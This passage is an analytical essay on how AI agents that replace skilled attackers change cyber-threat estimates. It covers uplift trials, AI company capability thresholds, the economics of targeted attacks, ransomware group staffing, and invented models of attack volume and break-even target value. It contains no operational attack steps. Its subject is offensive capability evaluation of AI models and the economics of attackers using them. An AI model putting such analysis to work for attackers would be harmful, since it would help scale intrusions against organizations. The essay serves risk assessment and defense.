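# AI agents as a substitute for skilled attackers: how threat estimates change when human labor no longer limits attacks

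## What uplift measures and how it is used to judge misuse risk

Uplift is how much more a person can do with an AI model than without it. People who study AI misuse use it to judge how much danger a model adds when someone wants to break into a computer network, defraud strangers or build a weapon. The comparison matters because a would-be attacker already has search engines, textbooks, forums and free hacking tools. If the attacker could have done the same damage with those alone, the model provided no uplift, even if its answers look alarming.

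Uplift measures how much a model helps a person, so it suits a model that answers questions better than one that can carry out the attack itself. When a model can attack on its own, how much better one person becomes matters less than how many attacks can run, what they cost and how few people they need. Companies have documented this difference most fully for computer intrusion, which means entering a network without permission to spy, steal, extort or destroy.

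### What an uplift trial assumes

The standard uplift study is designed like a medical trial. Researchers recruit people of roughly known skill, randomly divide them into two groups, and give both groups the same task and time limit. Both groups can use ordinary tools, but only one can also use the model. The uplift is the difference between the two groups' success rates. Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, describe such studies as measuring "improvements in user task performance". Their example is CyberSecEval 3, a 2024 set of security tests that includes "copilot" scenarios, in which a human operator works alongside a model. RAND, a US research institute, has also run an uplift study and later repeated it with agents.

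An example with invented numbers shows what the method assumes. Forty people with some technical training try to break into a practice network within two days. Of the 20 working without a model, 4 succeed, compared with 10 of the 20 who have one. The uplift is 30 percentage points, or a success rate two and a half times as high. To estimate the number of real break-ins, an analyst also has to supply how many such people might attack someone, and how often. If there are 100 of them, each with time for ten attempts a year, they make 1,000 attempts, and the model raises the yearly number of break-ins from 200 to 500.

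The figure of 1,000 is the same with and without the model, and it did not come from the trial. It rests on the assumption that a person works on every attempt from start to finish, and that these people and their working days are limited in number. A model that turns novices into passable attackers adds people to the 100, but each of them still works through one attempt at a time.

### Agents and substitution

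An agent is an AI model that uses tools in a loop, acting, reading the result and choosing its next step. In computer security, the tools are usually a command line and the programs a human tester would use. Substitution means that an agent does work a skilled attacker would otherwise have to do, rather than helping the attacker do it. Substitution could remove the human bottleneck, which is the limit that the number and working hours of competent attackers set on how many attacks can be run.

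Suppose the same 100 people now launch agents instead of working by hand. The agents succeed in 10 percent of their operations (an operation is one attempt against one target, successful or not), which is half the rate of the volunteers who had no model. But one person can look after twenty agents in the time that a single attempt used to take. That makes 20,000 operations a year and 2,000 break-ins, ten times the original number. A serious estimate of the number of attacks would also have to include the price of computing, the supply of suitable targets and how defenders respond. These figures show only that the success rate and the number of attempts can move in opposite directions.

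A trial of one person with one model cannot show how many operations could run at once, how long an agent can work usefully before it loses track of the task, or how many hours of human supervision each agent-run operation still needs. Testing one agent on one practice network without a human volunteer shows whether the agent can do the job, but not whether one person could run five such agents or five thousand.

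Public warnings often combine the two worries. In December 2025 OpenAI warned that its coming models might pose a "high" cybersecurity risk. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) gave the main reason for concern, which was that many more people might become able to carry out attacks. That is an uplift argument. The same article reported that models could now work longer on their own, "paving the way for brute force attacks", which is a substitution argument. The supporting evidence was a rise from 27 percent for GPT-5 in August to 76 percent for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November on capture-the-flag exercises, puzzles in which the solver breaks into a prepared system to find a hidden string. Such scores are consistent with either argument, so they can't show which one is right.

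### Google DeepMind's framework of 2025

Rodriguez and colleagues at Google DeepMind made an early attempt to separate the two. They distinguish "capability uplift", which means better skills and therefore more actors able to launch sophisticated attacks, from "throughput uplift", which means more attacks and faster ones. Their third category is new risks from autonomous systems, including agents that do reconnaissance or intrusion by themselves. Substitution, as defined above, falls partly under throughput uplift and partly under this third category. Throughput can rise because a model helps a person work faster or because the work no longer needs a person, and the paper's terms do not separate these cases.

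The method starts from the Cyberattack Chain, a standard seven-stage description of an attack from the defense company Lockheed Martin. The attacker studies the target (reconnaissance), prepares the malicious code or the deception (weaponization), gets it to the victim (delivery), uses a flaw to run the code (exploitation), sets up lasting access (installation), controls the compromised machines remotely (command and control), and steals or destroys what they were after (actions on objectives).

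The researchers then drew on more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, from over 20 countries, to identify seven typical kinds of attack, including phishing, malware and attacks through unknown software flaws. For each kind, they looked for bottlenecks, the stages that require the most time, effort or knowledge from a human attacker. They used detailed breach records from Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, and asked experts to estimate how much each stage required, relative to the others, in historical cases. They concede that such estimates are subjective, but focusing on bottlenecks is still sound. Making an easy stage easier hardly changes an attack, whereas automating a stage that used to take an expert months, such as discovering an unknown flaw, changes who can carry out the attack and how often.

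Evaluations should therefore measure how far a model lowers the cost of the bottleneck stages. The paper compares this to measuring inflation. Evaluators would track the cost of a "basket" of typical attacks, update the basket as real attacks change, and summarize a model's effect on those costs in a "cost differential score". The paper proposes measuring how long an AI takes compared with a human, how reliable it is, how much expertise its user still needs, and how well it can repeat a task across many targets, which is the only one of these measures directly about volume.

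The researchers ran a more conventional test. They gave an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash 50 unpublished challenges, with 30 commands allowed for each. It solved 11: both of the trivial ones, 4 of 8 easy, 4 of 28 medium and 1 of 12 hard. It did best at operational security, which includes avoiding detection (40 percent), and worst at exploiting vulnerabilities (about 6 percent). Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that AI at the time mainly gave attackers speed and scale rather than breakthrough abilities. That may well have been right, but solve rates on single challenges are weak evidence for a claim about scale. The model is also long out of date, though the paper's question about which stage of an attack takes the most resources remains useful.

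### How companies write their thresholds

AI companies turn such judgments into commitments through capability thresholds. A threshold describes something a model might be able to do, and the company promises certain safeguards once a model can do it. Good thresholds for computer security are hard to write. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, points out that capabilities considered advanced today may soon be commonplace, and that people can use the same skill at finding flaws to patch them or to exploit them.

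OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two levels of model capability. A model at the High level "could amplify existing pathways to severe harm", and one at the Critical level could open unprecedented ones. Severe harm means thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. High requires safeguards before release, and Critical requires them during development as well. To be worth tracking, a risk must also be new, meaning that nobody could bring about the same outcome with the tools of 2021 "at that scale, by that threat actor, or for that cost". Uplift trials test what a given threat actor can do, while substituting agents for skilled attackers mostly affects scale and cost.

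The table sorts the clauses of the framework by what they describe. The biological ones are there for contrast.

| Clause in OpenAI's framework | What it describes |
|---|---|
| Biology, High: gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat | Help to a person |
| Biology, Critical: enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat | Help to a person |
| Biology, Critical, alternative: completes the whole engineering or synthesis cycle without human intervention | Automation |
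| Cybersecurity, High: removes bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations | Scale |
| Cybersecurity, High, one route: automates whole operations against reasonably well-protected targets | Automation |
| Cybersecurity, High, other route: automates finding and exploiting useful vulnerabilities | Automation |
| Cybersecurity, Critical: finds and exploits zero-days in many well-protected critical systems without human intervention | Automation, across many systems |
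| Cybersecurity, Critical, alternative: plans and executes a novel attack from a high-level goal | Automation |
| Long-range Autonomy: carries out a long series of actions, enough for a High-level threat, without human direction | Automation over time |

(A zero-day is a software flaw that is exploited before its maker knows of it or has a fix.) OpenAI's High level for biology is an uplift threshold and includes the comparison with a person who has only older tools, but no clause at either cybersecurity level is about helping anyone. OpenAI also describes the harm at the High cybersecurity level in terms of quantity, as "automating and scaling the volume of existing cyberattacks". Long-range Autonomy, the clause that comes closest to addressing supervision, is in a list of research topics and is not itself a threshold.

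OpenAI's explanations of its High threshold have been looser than the definition in its framework. In a late 2025 post, OpenAI said High covers models that can develop working zero-day exploits against well-defended systems or "meaningfully assist" with complex, stealthy intrusions. The second criterion is about uplift, and the framework's definition has no equivalent.

The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that the High level requires "automating", although AI might make human attackers far more effective before it automates anything. That is a fair reading of the two routes in the definition, but the definition's main clause is about removing bottlenecks, and the word "including" introduces the routes as examples. A model that let one expert do the work of thirty would arguably meet the definition with a human still in charge.

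The bottleneck wording remains in version 2 of the framework, dated April 15, 2025. OpenAI repeated it in February 2026 in the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report on the first model that the company treated as High in cybersecurity. The wording may still change. OpenAI announced on August 18, 2026, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), that it would "evolve" the framework, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) described a rewrite already in progress.

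The February system card also shows what OpenAI accepts as evidence. The company looked at past incidents that caused severe harm and identified three skills that all of them required: discovering advanced exploits, automating an attack from end to end, and operating consistently enough to scale up the damage or stay hidden. It tests the model working alone on each skill, so none of the tests is an uplift trial.

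Consistency is the skill that most affects how many attacks an agent can carry out, and OpenAI scores it differently from peak ability. For capture-the-flag challenges, OpenAI uses pass@12, which counts a challenge as solved if any of twelve tries succeeds. For CVE-Bench, a set of real flaws in web applications, it uses pass@1, the success rate on a single try, because an agent that fails often costs more to run and is easier for defenders to notice. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90 percent on CVE-Bench. Its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex, which OpenAI had judged too inconsistent for the High level, scored 87 percent, so the margin at that boundary is small.

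The third test uses a cyber range, a simulated computer network for testing whether a person or an agent can carry out an attack from start to finish. OpenAI acknowledges that its range had no active defenders or monitoring and less clutter than a real network. It calls good results on all three tests necessary but not sufficient, and treated the model as High as a precaution. The tests also do not measure how many operations one person could keep going, which is the bigger gap because the threshold is about scaling.

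By late 2026 the argument had moved up to the Critical level. On August 7, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company could not rule out this level for its coming model Astra, and OpenAI paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded that Astra does meet the threshold, the first model to do so, because with the right tools and access it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems "without a person guiding each step". OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), later placed both new models at Critical for cybersecurity. Even when no one guides each step, a person may still choose the targets, supply the access and step in when a run goes wrong.

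*Offense at Scale*, a 2026 essay by Irregular, a firm that tests models for offensive skills, briefly compares the thresholds of the other two leading companies. It says Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses "Critical Capability Levels" to assess how far threat actors could use a model to carry out operations with severe consequences. That is closer to uplift than OpenAI's wording because it starts with an actor who uses the model. Irregular describes the thresholds in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy as having similar criteria, and takes all this as a sign that the companies have converged. The comparison is rough, because Irregular uses the looser paraphrase of OpenAI's High level and omits the clause about bottlenecks, so the agreement it describes does not cover scale.

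The evidence that Google DeepMind's 2025 approach has caught on is therefore mixed. OpenAI's definition, published the same year, shows a closely similar concern with bottlenecks, though this does not prove influence. OpenAI's February assessment relies on pass rates and does not use the cost differential score. Irregular comes closest to DeepMind's original reasoning. It criticizes an "autonomy-first bias" in earlier evaluations, which counted only complete attacks and so missed progress on the hard steps within them. An agent that takes over the one stage that used to require a specialist has already replaced scarce labor, even if a human directs the rest of the attack.

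Irregular calls the older situation, in which human labor limited attacks, "attacker scarcity". It gives the example of a software company with 50 employees, which faces little risk of an expert intrusion even if its defenses are poor, because the people capable of one spend their time on more valuable targets.

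## Why skilled labor has limited attacks

Being overlooked protects individuals as well as small companies. Most people neglect basic security precautions, yet only a small fraction of them seem to come to harm in a given year. Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research tried to explain this in *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (2010) and a later paper. His explanation depends on what attacks cost and earn, and hardly at all on the quality of people's defenses.

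Security textbooks traditionally imagined one defender facing one attacker who keeps trying until something works, so the defender has to block every possible attack. Herley's *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* pointed out that not everyone can be in this situation. About two billion people were online when it was written. Even if there were two million attackers, a third of the number of software developers in the world, users would outnumber them a thousand to one. The version in *Communications of the ACM*, *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale*, concludes that most assets escape "not because they are impregnable but because they are not targeted".

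### When an attack pays

The headcount does not settle the matter, since one person can send a million emails. It also matters how much work each target takes and what the attacker gets for it. Herley confines himself to attackers who want money. For them an attack makes sense only if

E{G} − C > 0

where G is the gain from an attempt, E{G} is its average over all attempts, including the failures, and C is the cost of an attempt. The cost includes finding the victim beforehand and turning stolen access into money afterward. If an attempt costs $500 and one in 20 succeeds, for instance, each success has to bring in more than $10,000.

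Herley calls cost "the principal brake on attacker effort", though people often treat the costs of cybercrime as too small to matter. He argues that if attacks cost nothing, criminals would attack every target all the time, and spam would crowd out all other traffic.

How fast the cost grows depends on the kind of attack. In a scalable attack, doubling the number of targets N adds little to the total:

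C(2N) ≪ 2·C(N)

Bulk phishing (deceptive emails sent to everyone) and self-spreading worms work this way. In a targeted attack, which Herley calls non-scalable, the total cost rises in proportion to N. An attack is targeted if someone has to do new work for each target, such as finding out which school a victim attended in order to answer a password-reset question, or writing a convincing email to one accountant. Most kinds of attack are targeted, although ordinary users mostly see scalable ones. Scalable attacks are also conspicuous, because a message sent to millions of people reaches defenders, who block it, and other criminals, who copy it.

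An agent can make a targeted attack cheaper, but not scalable in this strict sense, because each additional target requires more computing and the total cost still rises in proportion to the number of targets. A large enough reduction in the cost per target would, however, have much the same effect.

An attacker who works on targets one at a time reaches far fewer of them than a spammer does, so he has to earn more from each. In his 2010 paper, Herley argues that this is possible only if a few people have much more than everyone else and the attacker can see who they are. He gives wealth as an example, and puts the share of Americans with above-average wealth at under 2 percent. That figure looks low, but the argument only needs the share to be small. Attacking anyone outside that minority lowers the attacker's average return, so most people never experience a targeted attack, however weak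 their passwords are.

### Finding the profitable targets

The attacker still has to work out who is worth attacking. A target is profitable, in Herley's sense, if the attack would succeed and could bring in more money than it cost. Nobody can see this from outside, so the attacker has to guess from signs such as address, occupation or employer.

Let d be the share of all targets that are profitable, and T the share of attempts that must succeed for the business to pay. When d is small, Bayes' theorem gives approximately

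P(profitable | signs) ≈ d × P(signs | profitable) / P(signs | unprofitable)

The left side must be at least T, so the signs must be at least T/d times as common among profitable targets as among the rest. If 1 target in 10,000 is profitable (d = 0.0001) and the attacker needs 1 success in 20 attempts (T = 0.05), T/d is 500.

In a population of a million, that means 100 profitable targets. Even if the signs picked out all 100, they could wrongly pick out only about 1,900 of the other 999,900, or roughly one in 500. Few tests in any field are that selective. Herley compares this with mammograms, which flag women with cancer about 14.5 times as often as women without it, after decades of research and millions of examples. Criminals, unlike doctors, also can't collect the many examples they need to learn what profitable victims look like, because they would have to know that already to find them.

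Profitable targets quickly become harder to identify as they become rarer. When 1 in 100 targets is profitable, an attacker may see signs that make them 90 percent sure of a target. The same signs would leave them less than 1 percent sure if the share were 1 in 100,000. (The exact figure is about 0.9 percent. Herley gives 0.09 percent because he uses the approximation above, which fails for probabilities as high as 90 percent.) In his illustrative case, an attacker who needs one success in ten at a density of 1 in 100,000 can pick out fewer than 1 percent of the profitable targets. The rest are safe because attackers can't tell that they are worth attacking.

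However, T depends on what an attempt costs. If the full cost of an attempt fell to a tenth while the gain from a success stayed the same, the attacker would need only 1 success in 200 attempts, and the required ratio would fall from 500 to 50. That is still more than three times as selective as a mammogram, but many more targets would be worth attacking, even if the attacker got no better at breaking in or choosing victims.

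### Attackers who avoid new work

Herley's argument is mostly theoretical, but a related idea has better data behind it. *The Work-Averse Cyberattacker Model* (Allodi, Massacci and Williams, 2021) covers mass attackers, who go after large numbers of similar computers, but not the specialized groups that pursue a few valuable targets. In the model, a mass attacker pays a large one-time cost for each new exploit, the code that takes advantage of a particular flaw, but very little to keep using an existing one.

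An exploit loses value as people install patches. If a share θ of N computers has the flaw, the number still vulnerable after time t is

Nθe^(−λt)

where λ is the speed of patching. The attacker does best to wait until the old exploit no longer earns enough, and only then pay for a new one. The wait is longer when the new exploit costs more, and shorter when it opens up many computers that the old one could not reach. Allodi and colleagues therefore expected mass attackers to use one exploit per version of a program, to prefer flaws that are easy to exploit, and to be slow to adopt new ones.

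They tested this on attack signatures that the security company Symantec recorded on more than a million computers, some of them followed for up to three years. The analysis covers over two million records, each pairing two successive attacks on similar machines. For every type of software, the most common pair was the same flaw attacked twice. About 20 percent of attacks made 1,000 days apart still used the same exploit.

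Attackers used two exploits against Internet Explorer 7, an apparent exception to the prediction, but the second was the first one rearranged with different variable names, so it took almost no work to make. One pair of flaws is thin evidence that attackers will use extra exploits when these take little work, but it is the closest these data come to a test. In the model, too, as the work needed to make a new exploit approaches zero, the work-averse attacker becomes the textbook attacker, who may use any flaw at any time.

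The data come from one company's customers in 2013 or earlier, and the regression explains only about a tenth of the variation in how many machines were attacked. The data are consistent with the idea that attackers try to save effort, but they can't show who wrote the exploits or how many people could have written them.

Criminals have also left industrial control systems almost untouched, although these devices, which run factory equipment, power networks and the heating in large buildings, are poorly defended. Many of them obey commands from anyone who can reach them over the internet. In *When will my PLC support Mirai?* (2020), Dodson, Beresford and Thomas asked why the large-scale attacks that researchers had predicted for nearly a decade had not happened. They tracked more than 10,000 such devices over four years and found that the number online was growing and that owners seldom updated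 the software, so the devices remained easy targets.

To look for attackers, the researchers then used a year of data from 120 decoy devices that a security company had placed in 22 countries. The decoys recorded about 80,000 interactions, of which around 1,000 were attempts to change how the equipment behaved. Only nine of these attempts used an industrial protocol. The rest came from versions of Mirai, a program that hijacks webcams and routers, and were aimed at a decoy router. In a collection of over 70 million posts from cybercrime forums, the researchers found fewer than 30 relevant discussions. They concluded that the cybercrime community had "little competence or interest" in these systems. They had excluded posts in Russian, so they may have missed some of the more capable criminals, but this did not affect the decoy data.

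Dodson and colleagues explain why attackers have lacked both the competence and the interest to target industrial devices. An attacker would need specialist knowledge, months of work and thousands of dollars' worth of test equipment. The reward would be access to a small group of devices, since no single manufacturer had as many as 10,000 online. The devices hold little worth a ransom, and a factory can treat a locked one as an ordinary breakdown. Ready-made tools, meanwhile, could take over hundreds of thousands of household devices. This situation could change fast. Once Mirai's author had published its code, people who could never have written it were able to build their own networks of hijacked machines. Dodson and colleagues warn that a powerful tool could likewise let unskilled attackers reach targets that now seem too difficult.

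### What a skilled team consists of

More ambitious attacks need teams. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a study of how AI companies could protect their models from theft, RAND divides attackers into five levels of "operational capacity", each defined by the people, time and money behind a single operation. The table is based on the definitions as reprinted in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026).

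| Level | People | Time | Budget, up to | Typical actors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One person with limited professional skill | Several days | $1,000 | Hobbyists |
| 2 | One broadly capable professional | Several weeks | $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
| 3 | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | $1 million | Well-known criminal groups, industrial spies |
| 4 | 100 people from several professions | A year | $10 million | Many state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies |
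| 5 | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | The most capable states, for a handful of top priorities |

The fourth level's budget works out to $100,000 per person for a year's work, roughly a salary. But the levels also reflect resources other than labor. The upper ones assume infrastructure built up over years, access to communications networks and a government's legal protection, and the third includes disgruntled employees, who have little money but already have inside access. RAND acknowledges that a single scale simplifies these differences. It also notes that states reuse their tools, so later operations cost them much less than the first.

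Even so, the most capable attackers carry out few operations. According to leaked documents that RAND cites, US spy agencies carried out 231 offensive cyber operations in 2011. Under RAND's definitions, the leading states each carry out more than 100 fourth-level operations a year.

Criminal groups rarely disclose their staffing, but a Ukrainian security researcher exposed Conti's in February 2022 by leaking the group's internal chats. Conti, a leading ransomware group, encrypted its victims' files and demanded payment for the key. *Money Over Morals* (Gray, Cable and colleagues, 2023) analyzed more than 168,000 messages from 463 user names and traced the group's payments in Bitcoin.

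One manager's report to Conti's leader lists 52 people on the main team, 16 reverse engineers (who take software apart to see how it works), 6 researchers, 4 people gathering information from public sources, and a new team of 3. The monthly payroll for these 81 people was $146,294, or about $1,800 each. They were only part of the organization. The people who broke into networks had their own chat server and worked in three teams, each with one or two leaders.

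Running all this took a lot of administration. Krebs on Security (2022), a security news site, described departments with separate budgets and staff schedules, and a human resources department that was constantly interviewing. Check Point Research's *Leaks of Conti Ransomware Group Paint Picture of a Surprisingly Normal Tech Start-Up* also reports physical offices and bonuses. Gray and colleagues judged that the most important people at Conti were the managers who assigned work and approved pay and expenses, and that much of the work was mundane.

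Labor was also the main expense. Of the $31.2 million in costs that Gray and colleagues identified, $21.9 million went to addresses used only for salaries, and another $5.4 million to addresses that received both salaries and reimbursements. Wages made up 70 to 88 percent of the identified costs. Tools were expensive too, but Conti didn't have to buy them every month. Krebs on Security reported that the group spent about $60,000 to obtain Cobalt Strike, a commercial program for testing network defenses. Half of that went to a legitimate company that secretly bought the license. The $60,000 would have paid the 81 people for less than two weeks.

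These figures leave out the affiliates, outside partners who broke into a victim's network and ran the attack for a share of the ransom. Gray and colleagues could see how the money was split at 17 payment addresses. At nine of them, Conti kept 20 percent and the affiliate received 80 percent. Conti's traced income of $77.9 million was more than double its expenses, but much of it went to affiliates, so the difference was not all profit. The tracing was also incomplete. The analysis firm Chainalysis estimated Conti's income for 2021 alone at $180 million.

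### Too few people or too little profit

This evidence fits two explanations of why attacks were few. There may have been plenty of profitable targets but too few skilled people to attack them, or most targets may not have been worth attacking, even for a skilled person with time to spare. Cheap agents would have different effects under each explanation, but the second must first be divided into separate cases because Herley's cost C includes the attacker's labor.

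Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attempted attack takes $6,000 of skilled work and $1,000 of other costs, and that an agent could do the skilled work for $500. Agents would then cut the total cost from $7,000 to $1,500. A target with an expected gain of $20,000 was already worth attacking, so if nobody attacked it, the likely reason is that no skilled attacker was free. Agents would remove that shortage. A target with an expected gain of $5,000 would become profitable to attack. One with an expected gain of $800 would still be unprofitable, because the other costs alone exceed the gain. Agents would therefore change the outcome for only some of the targets that used to offer too little profit.

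The affiliates' 80 percent share is the best sign that skilled attackers were scarce. Conti supplied the software, the payment system and the staff, yet the people who could break into a company's network took most of the money. Some of that share must have covered their expenses and compensated them for the risk of arrest, so it doesn't reflect scarcity alone.

Ordinary programmers were much easier to find. Conti recruited them on general Russian job sites, sometimes without telling them what the work was for. it-sa 365 (2022), a trade site for the security industry, reported that forum users mocked the starting salary of $2,000 a month, and that recruiters had to keep hiring because the work was boring and turnover was high. Low pay and unpleasant work seem to explain this better than a shortage of programmers. Allodi and colleagues considered whether only a handful of people can write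 working exploits, which would also explain why attackers reuse old ones for so long. They couldn't test this but doubted it, since many sellers compete on underground markets. They also raised the possibility that suppliers and partners are hard to find and deal with. Conti employed recruiters and managers, which suggests that this difficulty was considerable. Every person hired could also leak information, and in August 2021 an unhappy affiliate published the group's training materials.

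For attacks on ordinary consumers, low profit is the more convincing explanation. According to Herley, a network of hijacked computers that sent a third of the world's spam in 2010 earned its owners about $2.7 million. Control of a thousand infected machines sold for $100 to $180. Stolen bank passwords sold for a tiny fraction of the account balances, because thieves had more trouble recruiting people to move the money than stealing the passwords. Cheaper break-ins would have added little to the profits of any of these businesses.

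Ransomware changed the economics of attacking organizations. Herley had mentioned it only as a possible strategy that worked best on people without good backups. By 2021, according to Chainalysis figures that Gray and colleagues cite, victims were paying more than $600 million a year, and groups like Conti were hiring on a correspondingly large scale. The supply of attackers evidently grew when there was more money to be made, although each new person had to be found, paid and managed. For intrusions into companies, then, labor was the largest identifiable cost and also took effort to expand. Cheap agents would increase attacks whether the limit was the cost of labor or the difficulty of expanding it.

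Spies and saboteurs don't have to make a profit, so Herley's condition does not restrain them. Workforce size and political caution are more plausible limits. An intelligence agency with a long list of targets it lacks the staff to pursue could put AI agents to work immediately.

A change in who gets attacked would show which explanation was right about crime. If skilled people were scarce, agents would first increase attacks on the kinds of organizations that criminals already extort. If skilled work cost too much, the typical victim would become smaller and poorer, and firms with 50 employees would see more attacks.

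## The threat estimate when computing replaces labor

The number of attacks depends on how much skilled work is available, how many hours and dollars an attempt takes, how often attempts succeed, and how much a success brings in. This is true whether attackers lacked skilled people or worthwhile targets. A simple model can connect these quantities. It assumes that every attempt takes the same time and money and has the same chance of success, and that defenders never respond, but it still shows which quantities matter most once agents do the work.

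### How many attacks a group can run

Suppose a group of attackers has L hours of skilled work available in a year, and B dollars to spend on computing and other purchases. Each operation takes h human hours and c dollars. The number of attempts A is the smaller of two limits:

A = min(L / h, B / c)

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the group can expect A × p successes. Some of these may bring in nothing, because a criminal group can negotiate with only so many victims and launder only so many payments. (For a spy agency, the equivalent might be the number of stolen archives its analysts can read.) If M is the largest number of successes the group can cash out in a year, the number that pay is

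S = min(A × p, M)

The figures in this example are invented. A group has ten operators who each work 1,500 hours a year, so L is 15,000. An operation takes 300 hours, which allows 50 attempts a year. If 40 percent succeed, the group gets into 20 networks. Its tools cost little, so only labor limits how many attempts it can make.

Now the operators get a model that halves the time each attempt takes but leaves their success rate unchanged, so they make 100 attempts and succeed 40 times. The model gives them uplift, but their labor still limits how many attempts they can make.

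Next, agents take over the attacks. Each attempt needs 3 hours of human supervision and $500 of computing, and the group has $1 million for computing. The operators have enough time for 5,000 attempts, but the money covers only 2,000. The agents succeed less often than the people did, but even at 10 percent they produce 200 successes. If the group can cash out only 60 of them, it earns nothing from the other 140.

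The million dollars does not cover wages. If it also had to cover the supervisors' time at $60 an hour, each attempt would cost $680, and the group could afford about 1,470 attempts and expect 147 successes.

The cap on cashing out reduces the advantage of agents over uplift from five times as many paying successes to one and a half times as many. It helps victims less, because a group that makes all 2,000 attempts still breaks into 140 organizations that it never earns money from, and those organizations have to clean up their networks. A group that knew its limit could stop after about 600 attempts and save $700,000.

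### Which targets become worth attacking

The number of attempts a group can make does not show whether they are worth making. For that, Herley's condition that the average gain must exceed the cost can be turned around. If C is the full cost of an attempt, including labor, and v is what the attacker gains from a success, an attack pays when

v > C / p

The right side is the cost per success, which is also the break-even target value. At $60 an hour, 300 hours of human work cost $18,000, and with a 40 percent success rate the target has to be worth more than $45,000. An agent's attempt costs $680 and succeeds one time in ten, so the break-even value is $6,800. The agent's attempt costs about a twenty-sixth as much but succeeds only a quarter as often, so the break-even value falls to between a sixth and a seventh of the human figure.

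The table adds two cases less favorable to the attacker. In one, the agents need 30 hours of supervision per attempt, and in the other they succeed only 2 percent of the time. The success counts do not account for any limit on cashing out.

| Invented case | Human hours per attempt | Success rate | Attempts a year | Successes | Break-even target value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | 300 | 40% | 50 | 20 | $45,000 |
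| People with a helpful model | 150 | 40% | 100 | 40 | $22,500 |
| Agents | 3 | 10% | 2,000 | 200 | $6,800 |
| Agents that need more supervision | 30 | 10% | 500 | 50 | $23,000 |
| Agents that rarely succeed | 3 | 2% | 2,000 | 40 | $34,000 |

Both kinds of weaker agent do about as well as people with a helpful model. A threat estimate can therefore be wrong by a large factor if it assumes that agents need almost no human attention or that they succeed as often as skilled people.

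Costs that agents do not reduce also matter more than they did before. If every attempt requires another $1,000 for rented servers and stolen passwords, the break-even value rises from $45,000 to $47,500 for people and from $6,800 to $16,800 for agents. The increase is larger for agents because they make ten attempts for every success.

How many more targets become worthwhile depends on how target values are distributed. Suppose there are a million organizations, each worth at least $1,000 to an attacker, and the number worth more than a given amount halves whenever that amount doubles:

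N(v) = 1,000,000 × (1,000 / v)

About 22,000 organizations are worth more than $45,000, and about 147,000 are worth more than $6,800. If (1,000 / v) is raised to the power of 1.5, lowering the threshold from $45,000 to $6,800 increases the number of organizations above it 17-fold, from about 3,300 to 56,000. But if no organization is worth between $6,800 and $45,000, the number does not change.

These targets would be profitable to attack, but that doesn't mean someone will attack them. A single group with 2,000 attempts could use them all on the 22,000 organizations that were already worthwhile. It has a reason to attack poorer organizations if they are easier to break into, if other groups have already reached the rich ones, or if it can't tell rich from poor. Herley's work on finding victims suggests that attackers often can't make this distinction.

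Others have made the same argument without the arithmetic. Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, describe a criminal who seeks the largest total profit from many different victims and is limited mainly by human labor. Agents would let this criminal target obscure and poorly maintained systems that attackers used to ignore. Koch (2026), in *Agentic AI and the Industrialization of Cyber Offense*, expects the same for Germany's small and mid-sized companies, but does not estimate the number of attackers or attempts.

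Zhuo and colleagues go further and write that failures do not meaningfully constrain such an attacker, because they assume that another attempt costs almost nothing. At $680 an attempt, an attacker whose agent succeeds once in a thousand tries spends $680,000 per success, and few victims are worth that much. A lower success rate hurts the attacker unless the cost of an attempt falls at least proportionally.

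### What an uplift trial would record

An uplift trial could detect the second case in the table if researchers timed participants as well as counting their successes. They would see that the model halved the hours needed, and an analyst could infer that the same people can now make twice as many attempts.

The agents would look like a step backward. A trial that compared them with unaided people would record an uplift of minus 30 percentage points, although the group now has ten times as many successes. To overtake the people with a helpful model, the agents only need to succeed more than 2 percent of the time. (Below about 1.5 percent, each success costs more than it did when people worked alone, so the group would need richer victims than before.)

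Supervision time, which such a trial does not measure, determines whether people are still the bottleneck. In the example, the labor and money limits are equal when an attempt takes 7.5 human hours. If an attempt needs more than that, saving an hour of supervision allows more attempts. If it needs less, the group runs out of money before it runs out of time, so further savings in labor don't allow more attempts. Halving the price of computing would then double the number of attempts to 4,000.

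Agents would also change which measures reduce attacks. If the police arrested six of the ten operators in the original group, the remaining four could make 20 attempts a year instead of 50. With agents, four people would still have the 6,000 hours needed to supervise 2,000 attempts, so the arrests would not reduce the number of attacks. Cutting off the group's access to computing, or to the accounts that pay for it, would reduce that number.

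### How published models count attackers and attempts

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), published by the AI risk management research organization SaferAI, contains one of the most detailed sets of estimates. The researchers modeled nine kinds of attack, from amateur phishing to espionage by leading states. For each, they multiplied the number of attackers by the attempts each makes in a year, the probability of success and the harm per success. They estimated these factors first for a world without useful AI, and then for attackers with an AI that can solve particular tasks from two hacking benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench.

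Nine human experts estimated the effect of AI in one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses. For all nine scenarios, the researchers also had a language model give estimates in the role of five different experts.

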